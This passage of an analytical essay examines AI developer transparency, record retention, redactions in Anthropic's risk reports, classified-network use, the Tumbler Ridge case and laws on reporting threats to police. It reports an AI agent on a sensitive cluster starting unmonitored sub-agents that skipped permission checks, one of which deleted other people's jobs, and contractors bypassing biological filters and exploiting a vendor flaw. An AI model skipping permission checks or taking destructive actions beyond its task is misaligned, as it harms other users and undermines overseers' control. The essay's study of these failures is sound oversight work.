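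Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, gives the reasoning: substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the same person can hold many short conversations. Each contractor had on average about 2,700 exchanges over the eleven months, so the length of a single conversation is weak evidence of how much help someone received. To measure that, an investigator would have to group the transcripts by contractor. Mowshowitz also doubts that substantial help requires repeated interaction, since someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

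All of this was possible because Anthropic had retained the contractors' transcripts. If it had kept them for only 30 days, a review that began in April would have covered about one of the eleven months. The contractors were doing paid work on a company platform, so they had a weaker claim to an unrecorded conversation than a patient asking about a symptom. Their case doesn't show that a developer should keep everyone's chats for a year.

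The discovery also changed an earlier risk rating. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The company now says that this assessment did not consider its human feedback platforms, and that the risk in February was "low". The difference between the labels is vague, but readers in February could not have learned from the report that it left out a whole group of users, even if they had checked every argument in it.

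Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. It learned of another that April from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a vendor's data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, which is creditably fast, but its response depended on someone outside the company noticing. It says that nobody reached model weights or customer data.

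### A case with no transcript

An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's AI use. According to rud.is, old instructions caused the agent to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and these were not monitored either. One of them deleted many of other people's jobs, which is how Anthropic found out.

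Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, and the company could have tested it with a transcript, by checking which jobs the agent had listed before the deletion and what it had written about them. Without one, the company has to judge the agent's behaviour by its result, and an agent that deliberately deleted the jobs to free up capacity for its own task would have left the same damage. Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

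### Credit for a voluntary confession

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the Risk Reports but now praises the company for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it hopes the disclosure will prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. A warning this specific could well do so, since another company can check whether its filters apply to its own contractors.

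Criticising Anthropic more harshly than companies that have disclosed nothing would also discourage future disclosures. A developer with no published failures may have looked less carefully, or may have found failures and not reported them.

But in Bovens's terms, Anthropic was the actor and also filled most of the forum's role. It found the contractor problem, chose how to investigate it, judged the result and decided what the public would read. One body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could have brought in an outside reviewer. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps to choose its board, and since 29 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) has allowed it to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one when the August report appeared. An outside reviewer might have agreed with every conclusion, but could also have asked to see the other 348 red-teaming transcripts.

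### Trade secrets

Companies also have more established ways to keep outsiders from examining their systems, such as trade secrecy. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge sentenced a man to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its maker treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so the defendant could check the personal information behind his score but not how the program had used it. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required later reports containing such scores to warn judges about the secrecy and other limitations of the scores.

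A judge who is warned that information is missing still doesn't have that information. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that protective orders are a better tool, because they let the other side examine confidential evidence but restrict what it may do with it. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so showing it to a defendant's expert who may not pass it on need not destroy that value.

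AI developers have another reason for secrecy, because a published description of a filter can help people evade it. Suppose a developer bans a novelist over a murder scene, and she asks what in the text triggered the ban. A precise answer might also help someone planning a murder. This is a good reason not to publish the filter's rules, but a weak reason to withhold them from a reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential. A developer's interest in preventing misuse can also be hard to separate from its commercial interests. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company redacts material either because it could aid misuse or because it is commercially sensitive. Readers can evaluate a redaction much better if they know which reason applies.

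### Privacy as a reason to refuse

A company can refuse to open its records more persuasively by citing its users' privacy than by citing its profits. Rory Van Loo's *Privacy Pretexts* (2022) examines how companies use the privacy argument against the people it is meant to protect. Banks under investigation by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have withheld files, saying they contain sensitive customer data, although the bureau wanted the files in order to protect those customers. Large platforms have also cited privacy when denying data to competitors. Van Loo calls regulators, competitors and others who help people their "data allies", and argues that privacy law should accommodate their access to data.

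Pretexts often contain some truth, which makes them hard to reject outright. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the adverts they saw. Facebook objected that the tool collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its obligations under a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. The Commission publicly replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook might still have had a reasonable concern about the extension, but it was wrong to claim that the order left it no choice.

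The privacy claim is often stronger for chatbots, since a conversation usually reveals more than an advert. When the New York Times and other publishers sought a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case, OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the dispute and that handing them over would invade users' privacy. The court ordered it to produce the sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping possible evidence from its opponents, but its argument could still be correct, because its users also had an interest in keeping their conversations from the publishers' lawyers.

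An inspector can test a company's privacy objection by proposing a narrower disclosure that removes the privacy problem, which is more useful than guessing at the company's motives. Suppose the letting agency refuses to show a rejected applicant its agent's log because the log contains other applicants' details. The inspector could propose replacing each name with a code and adding a column that records whether the name sounds foreign. This would allow a comparison of refusal rates without revealing who applied. If the agency still refuses, privacy is probably not its main concern. The company's other conduct is also evidence. A developer that lets contractors read chats to improve its product, but says no researcher could safely see any, needs to explain the difference.

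Some disclosures can't be narrowed by redacting names. If a man threatened his former wife, his exact words may be the evidence, and removing the personal details could remove their meaning. Whether to disclose the record then depends on who will read it and what they may do with it.

### What the published version leaves out

Companies can also publish part of a record, which readers may mistake for the whole. Redaction is more honest than unmarked omission because it shows that something is missing. In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted both the title and text of an appendix, so readers know that something was withheld but not its subject. In the August version, it redacted caveats on six of ten security measures that protect the model's weights. As rud.is points out, readers can't tell which six, so they must treat all ten as potentially weaker than they appear.

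Anthropic gives a good reason for one of its August redactions. Its internal monitoring has weaknesses, including simple ways to switch it off. The company describes them only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. Its current models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess the monitoring system's most important ones, so a public description could give later models information that today's apparently lack. But the company shouldn't use this reason to leave a weakness in place for years, because the redaction also keeps people who would press for a repair from knowing what to ask for.

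Another redaction is harder to defend. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft of the August report for misrepresentations and omissions. Its 24-minute review described the section on misalignment as largely faithful. But according to the review, Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and could have included an abstract version without harm. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it did not publish the incident.

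The review is weak evidence of completeness, since a company's own model may share the company's blind spots and, as the text acknowledges, has a conflict of interest. Criticism that goes against the company's interest is more credible, particularly when the company agrees with it. The public now knows that an important incident happened but can't learn anything from it.

An outsider with the full text can check whether redactions are fair, as METR has done several times. METR (2025) found that the redactions in Anthropic's pilot risk report were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. METR (2026) received the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and assessed its redactions against four criteria. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR's version of that section in the February report had five passages missing from the public one. Readers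 still have to rely on METR's judgement, but METR doesn't decide what to hide and has less to lose than Anthropic if the hidden passages are embarrassing.

Anthropic largely decides whether its redactions are reviewed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February version of the company's policy required a review only if a model was "highly capable", which was a very high bar, and if Anthropic itself considered the report "significantly redacted". A fixed rule, such as requiring a review whenever a report omits a whole incident, would be cruder but harder to avoid.

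Unmarked omissions, such as misuse cases that a developer leaves out of its published examples, are more worrying than visible redactions because readers can't count them. Mowshowitz's generally positive view of the August report depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst cases, and he couldn't tell from the report whether it had.

### Use on classified networks

Governments can keep even the developer from seeing how they use its model. A classified network is physically or technically separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearance may use it. In early 2026, Claude was available on such networks through Palantir, a defence software company, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of its use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, one against mass surveillance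 of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The government argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied in a court declaration in March that once Claude was installed on an isolated government system, the company could not switch it off remotely, change it without the Pentagon's help, or see what users typed.

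This answered the accusation of sabotage, but it also showed how little Anthropic could do to enforce its restrictions. If an analyst had used Claude to sort the phone records of thousands of Americans, the company would probably have learned about it only from a leak or from the customer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic would not comment. A contractual ban has some value without monitoring, since officials may follow it and a court or inspector may later enforce it, but the developer has to trust the customer to report its own breach.

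OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, said it would keep more control by providing its models only through the cloud, running its own classifiers and involving staff with security clearance. It argued that this would let it check for itself whether the Pentagon respected the agreed limits. This is better than no visibility, but a classifier may not be able to tell lawful from unlawful surveillance. A request to find patterns in a list of phone numbers looks the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. The difference may lie in where the list came from, which the conversation might not mention.

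Cleared staff at the developer who spotted a breach could object internally but could not tell anyone outside the classified system. Parliamentary committees, inspectors general and courts with access to secret material are better suited to oversee such use, since they have legal authority over the government and a company does not. Giving a private developer a view of every military operation would also create another place from which secrets could leak, and give unelected executives influence over decisions that belong to a government. These are good reasons to move oversight to public bodies, but only if those bodies know that a model was involved.

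### How much do companies disclose about use?

Outside classified systems, developers usually know far more than anyone else about how people use their models. Anthropic predicted in its September report on misuse, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that developers would continue to have a view of real-world threats that even governments lack. It had identified about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days, though it could not tell whether the people involved meant harm. Without the company's disclosure, a health ministry would have had no comparable figure.

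The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic comparison of what developers publish. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney each received 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

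The fall in the average overstates how much practices worsened, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before. The finding about use is more reliable because it compares subjects within a single edition. It also fits the companies' incentives, since they gain more from publishing test scores, which help sell a model, than from publishing how many users asked it for medical advice and received a wrong answer.

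A high score does not show that the disclosed information is correct. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the index, lists human annotation among the ways Anthropic acquires data. A reader could have learned from it that people were paid to create or label material for Claude, but not that their conversations bypassed the biological filters, because Anthropic itself had not noticed. The index measures what companies are willing to publish about what they know, so raising scores would reduce secrecy but do little to uncover problems that companies have missed through neglect.

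### Does seeing lead to control?

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. People can look inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without having the power to change it. Disclosure can harm vulnerable people whose information becomes public. A company can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. A system may also change after someone has looked at it, so a correct description can become misleading within months.

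Several of these limits apply to the August *Risk Report*. It is 186 pages long, and most of the press coverage led with something other than the contractor case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), for example, focused on the higher misalignment rating and an unreleased model. A reader with only an hour could easily have missed the contractor disclosure, though nothing suggests that Anthropic buried it on purpose, and a shorter document would have given critics less to examine. The report also came out about four months after the fault ended, too late for outsiders to do anything to limit it.

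Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should examine software, companies and institutions as a whole rather than expect to find the answer in the code. The contractor case supports this conclusion. Someone who studied only the biological classifiers might have found them excellent. The problems were a setting that kept the classifiers from running, vendors with poor screening, and a risk assessment that omitted a group of users.

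Their argument is much stronger against relying on publication alone than against keeping and disclosing records. Anthropic's staff could read the transcripts, knew what to look for and had the authority to turn the filters back on, so they used the information to correct the problem. In the case of the deleted jobs, equally capable staff had no transcript and could only guess. Members of the public would have understood little of the same 133 million exchanges and had no power to act on them, and the contractors would have lost their privacy for no benefit. The effect of disclosure depends on whether the recipient can interpret the records and act on them. A regulator able to do both might need only a few hundred of the transcripts, if it had the right to choose which ones.

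## When should conversations reach the police or a court?

Police officers and judges can do more with a conversation than almost any other reader. They can use it to stop a shooting, but they can also search the home of someone who was only joking. Conversations reach them mainly when a developer volunteers one because its reviewers fear that somebody will get hurt, or when the authorities use legal powers to obtain one.

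### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded about 25 other people, and took her own life. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

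O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the user's account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral.

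Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed her posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence. They discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Its complaint alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school* reports. If this allegation is true, the filter and the reviewers worked as intended, and the failure lay in the threshold for referral or in how managers applied it.

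Some threshold is necessary because the police can't visit everyone who writes about guns. But people planning violence may not tell a chatbot whom they will attack, how and when. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible for this reason, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company would have referred the account under the new criteria. They would probably also cover a man who asks a chatbot where his former wife lives and mentions that he has bought a gun, even if he gives no date.

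O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably began before the shooting. She doesn't say whether OpenAI applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Doing so might have identified this account in time, and there is much less to read in past bans for violence than in each day's new conversations. It would only have worked if the company had kept the flagged chats, which is a good reason to keep such records longer than 30 days.

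The ban itself achieved little. Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has a system for spotting banned users who return. Banning someone who seems violent stops the product from helping them through that account, but it doesn't warn anybody, and it can prevent the company from seeing whether the person is becoming more dangerous.

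British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*. A call to the RCMP, Canada's federal police force, might have done so, but the police would have received a report of violent scenarios eight months in advance, and OpenAI had not been able to identify a clear plan. Their response would have depended on what else they knew about her.

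### Mistakes in both directions

A human reviewer can also clear an account that the software was right to flag. A woman suing OpenAI in California alleges that this happened with her ex-boyfriend, who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), her complaint says OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The next day, a safety team reviewed and restored the account, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. She says she also reported him, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more. He later faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

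If her allegations are accurate, her report should have been given much more weight than the original flag. Most flags for violence are false alarms, but a complaint from someone who says a user is stalking her is evidence from outside the conversation. A developer could check such complaints against its own flags with little effort and treat a match as a serious case.

In September 2026, a referral by Anthropic led to a felony charge. A woman in Lee County, Florida, had allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and she mentioned a new gun in a message the next day. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, its reviewers reported it, and police arrested her at home without incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. She described the conversation as a diary.

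That description may matter in court. The Florida statute covers threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A threat in a locked paper diary would hardly count. Her messages may count only because Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats, so the monitoring that exposed the threat might also have made it a crime. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic warns users in its privacy policy about disclosure to the police. Whatever the court decides, Anthropic had good reason to take seriously a threat followed by a new gun.

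The table lists this case with others that reached the police in 2026. The South Korean case comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026).

| Chatbot, place and month | What the user reportedly wrote about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Florida, March | Killing his ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Claude, San Antonio, August | A shooting at a nearby elementary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
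| Claude, San Francisco, August | A threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and a rifle he said he had bought | No arrest or charge |
| Claude, Lee County, September | Shooting up the sheriff's office | Felony charge |
| Claude, South Korea, November | Bombing Anthropic's headquarters | Home search found nothing; charges under review |

The South Korean man told police that he was angry at Claude's answers and had been swearing at it as a joke. Officers decided that he posed no danger. Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI immediately, but police didn't search the man's home until eight days after his message, by which time a real bomber could have acted.

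Two of these users threatened Anthropic. Like anyone else, the company can call the police about threats to its staff, but it might apply a lower threshold when it is the target, and outsiders can't check whether it does. News outlets are also more likely to cover cases in which the police acted, so the table is weak evidence of how often referrals are mistaken. Anthropic's report on government requests would not help, because it leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

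### Should the law require companies to report threats?

Neither the United States nor Canada generally requires a company to report a threat of violence. The US Stored Communications Act limits when communications providers may give customers' messages to the government, with an exception, as Van Dort explains, for when a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canadian privacy law similarly provides that companies "may" disclose such information, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

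Van Dort argues that this leaves the public dependent on each company's discretion. She proposes that companies report serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. The experts would apply the same standard whichever chatbot the user had chosen, and they would have no commercial interest in the decision.

It is hard to decide what should trigger the duty to report. If companies had to report whatever their algorithms flag, as Van Dort suggests, false alarms would overwhelm the tipline. If their staff filtered the flags first, companies would regain much of the discretion she objects to. And if the duty covered only threats a company knows about, companies would have a reason to know less, for example by employing fewer reviewers. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may already encourage this, since OpenAI is easier to blame than it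 would be if nobody there had looked at the account.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a duty to report. Geist warns that low thresholds could expose users to police investigations over what they write in private, and that the reasoning behind such a duty would also extend to emails and stored documents. The comparison with email is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike an email provider, writes the replies, so one that answers questions about weapons has contributed to what happens next.

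Geist would instead judge companies on whether they follow sound, public procedures. If OpenAI had published its reporting threshold in detail in early 2025, threat-assessment specialists could have pointed out that attackers don't always announce a time and place, though publication alone would not have led OpenAI to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. Publishing a general standard like this would do little to help potential attackers avoid detection.

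### The comparison with therapists

Supporters of a duty to report often point to therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

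A therapist knows the patient's name and history, has training in judging danger, and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at a developer reads text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. Even for therapists, California now limits the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI has not said that Van Rootselaar identified such a victim, so a therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty to warn. The case of the man looking for his former wife fits the rule much better.

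Some evidence also suggests that the therapists' duty backfires. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared US states with different rules and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients with violent thoughts may stop confiding in therapists who would have helped them. The comparison can't show whether this happened, and other differences between the states may explain part of the result. Still, a reporting rule could lead to more deaths if it kept dangerous people away from help.

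Whether this applies to chatbots depends on whether they help such people. A man who asks how to stop himself from hitting his partner may get useful advice, and fear of the police could deter him from asking. But the lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT reinforced violent ideas. If the allegations are true, deterring some of those conversations would be no loss.

False accusations are a more certain harm. Van Dort accepts that a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. Anthropic's figures on banned accounts give a rough idea of how often a developer reverses its decisions. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and granted about one in ten appeals (42,000 of 398,000), according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Most of these bans probably had nothing to do with violence, so this is not an error rate for threats. An armed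 police visit can also do harm that, unlike a ban, cannot be reversed.

These considerations favour a narrow duty to tell the police once a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious threat to an identifiable person or place. Managers could then no longer overrule the reviewer to avoid an awkward call. The law would also have to stop companies from escaping the duty by dismissing their reviewers.

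### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced a weaker proposal, Bill C-34 (the Safe Social Media Act), on 10 June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is immediately available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

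A new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, but the bill does not require companies to call the police. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they have for escalating chats to the RCMP. This disclosure requirement is close to what Geist wanted. It would have exposed OpenAI's threshold to criticism, although a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none.

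A critic in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* fears that the "crisis intervention services" might include the police. But as the government describes the rule, the chatbot refers the user to the service without sending it the conversation, so nothing would reach the police unless the user made contact. That protects the man who needs help with his temper, but it leaves the former wife unaware that she is in danger.

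By early December the bill had one day of public testimony left before the House of Commons heritage committee, and amendments will follow in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). It must then pass both the House and the Senate. DLA Piper expects that it could take years for every provision to come into force because much depends on later regulations.

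### Why self-harm is different

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Reporting a violent user protects people who never agreed to the risk, but reporting a suicidal user overrides the wishes of the person the report is supposed to protect. Suicidal people who expect police at their door may tell nobody how they feel. Police officers may also be the wrong people to send, and a helpline can talk to someone without learning their name.

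This reasoning is weaker for children, who already have adults making many decisions for them. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. This policy is sensible for most families but could be dangerous for a child whose parents are the cause of her distress. The reasoning is also weak for an adult who says she has just taken an overdose. She needs an ambulance, and if she is only given a phone number, help may come too late.

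Bill C-34 would require the same interruption whether the user threatens herself or others, but the guidelines on notifying the RCMP would cover only harm to others. The same person can pose both risks. The judge handling the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits described a user who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, and who killed eight people before taking her own life. A company that treated such a conversation only as a self-harm case could miss the danger to others.

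### The existing duty to report child abuse material

US law does require companies to report one kind of content, child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of it on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the report to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. The law does not require companies to search for the material, although many do.

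In the first half of 2026, Anthropic submitted 15,079 such reports. About 84% (12,614) came from hash-matching against known illegal images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

The figures show why this duty is a poor model for threats. Possessing the material is itself a crime, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next, and a match with a known image leaves little to interpret. A threat in a chat is more like the cases the classifier finds, where mistakes are easier to make. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had flagged a father who photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

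### When the authorities ask

Investigators who already suspect someone don't have to wait for a referral. In the United States, they can get basic account details with a subpoena, a demand for records that often doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. OpenAI asks for a warrant before it hands over the content of conversations, and a judge issues one only on evidence that the search is likely to turn up proof of a crime.

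Such requests have been rare so far. OpenAI reported 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts in response. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement. Both reports cover periods before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and police forces that now receive referrals from developers will probably think of asking for chats more often.

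An investigator can also start from a conversation and look for the person. In October 2025 *Forbes* described what it believed to be the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about prompts he had typed, and investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI for the user's identity. The search was narrow because the agent had the exact text. A demand for the identity of everyone who had asked about a certain poison would also cover people with innocent reasons, such as crime novelists and worried parents.

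It is unclear how far the Stored Communications Act protects these records. On 3 December 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chats, which OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to keep sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding decided only one argument in a dispute over sealing, and other courts may disagree. The Act usually stops a party to a civil lawsuit from getting the content of someone's emails directly from the email provider, so if it doesn't cover chatbots, their users have less protection than people who email each other.

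### *United States v. Heppner*

The authorities can also obtain a conversation without involving the developer. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work through his defence. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents because he had given Claude information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them.

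In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim that lawyer-client privilege protected Heppner's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The judge also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. A separate rule that protects lawyers' preparations for a case did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own.

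The absence of a lawyer is a stronger reason to deny privilege than the privacy policy. Email companies also hand over data when the law requires it, yet emails between a client and his lawyer remain privileged. The judge left open whether the result would have been different if a lawyer had directed the client to use the tool. In the same month, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT work of a woman representing herself in an employment case. People preparing for court therefore can't be sure whether a judge will protect their conversations with an AI. A developer's short retention period doesn't help someone who has copies at home.

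### Two orders in the *New York Times* case

In the copyright lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, one order made the company keep chats and another made it hand some over. Press accounts often confuse the two orders.

| | Preservation order | Production order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 May 2025 | 7 November 2025; upheld on 5 January 2026 |
| What OpenAI had to do | Keep output logs that it would otherwise delete | Give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed |
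| Which chats | Those due for deletion while the order applied, with exemptions for some business customers | A random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Who could read them | A small legal and security team at OpenAI | The publishers' lawyers and experts, under confidentiality rules |

The preservation order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, not to give them to the *New York Times*. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the court lifted the order on 9 October. OpenAI again removes chats that users deleted after that on its normal schedule. But it had to keep what it had already saved under the order, so a chat deleted in July 2025 may have remained after the order ended.

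The orders also affected privacy differently. OpenAI had to preserve conversations from a vast number of people, though few new people could read them. It had to produce far fewer conversations, but those went to outsiders. A user who knew only that a court had ordered OpenAI to "save everything" might have worried about storage rather than disclosure.

### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

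Altman responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", and said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. He has suggested exceptions for threats to life and plans to harm others. A privilege would keep chats out of legal proceedings, but it would not stop a developer from reading flagged chats or voluntarily giving them to the police. With a privilege, the patient with the lump in her neck could keep her messages from an opponent's lawyers, but she would need a separate duty of confidentiality to keep them from OpenAI's reviewers.

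The best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer received counselling from a social worker after shooting a man dead, and the man's family wanted the notes. The US Supreme Court protected them, reasoning that therapy depends on trust, and that without a privilege patients would hold back and much of the evidence would never exist. Chatbot users may hold back for the same reason, and some of them can't afford a therapist.

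But therapists accept obligations in return for privilege, including training, licensing and, in many places, a duty to protect potential victims. A chatbot has no licence that could be revoked. Bill C-34 would require companies to reduce the risk of chatbots posing as licensed professionals, so it would be strange to give chatbots the same privilege as those professionals.

A privilege for everything people type would also cover too much, because it would protect the letting agency's instruction to turn away certain applicants along with the owner's letters about her divorce. A narrower privilege could cover people seeking help with their health, a legal problem or emotional distress, and exclude instructions that an AI agent carries out. Judges could inspect disputed passages in private, as they already do with lawyers' files. They could also apply the existing exception for people who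 use a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud.

The proposal could also shield the developer. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the chats are central evidence of what ChatGPT told the shooter, who is dead and can't consent to their release. British Columbia says OpenAI refused to show it the chats. If OpenAI could have claimed a privilege on the shooter's behalf, it might have kept out evidence against itself, and on firmer legal ground than the arguments Corley rejected. Companies already cite their customers' privacy to resist investigations of their own conduct, and a privilege would make that objection much stronger.

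Lawmakers could prevent this by giving the privilege to the user alone and barring the developer from relying on it in a case about its own system. A user who sues could then release her own chats. Cases brought by a user's victim are harder. In the stalking case, for example, the ex-boyfriend has a privacy interest and a strong reason to refuse to release his chats. A judge could then admit the relevant exchanges and redact the rest. Corley did something similar with the shooter's chats. She granted the plaintiffs' request to redact tactical advice about weapons, but refused to redact possible sexual content because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor were a central issue in the case.

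## Can AI use be monitored without reading conversations?

Aggregate analysis reports patterns across many conversations without reporting the content of any one, so it can expose much less than reading them would. A health ministry can use it to learn how many people ask chatbots about symptoms, and a developer can use it to check whether a new kind of scam is spreading. A court deciding what a chatbot told a particular user still needs that user's conversation. Other techniques keep the conversations but prevent the company storing them from reading them alone, or at all.

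### How Anthropic Insights works

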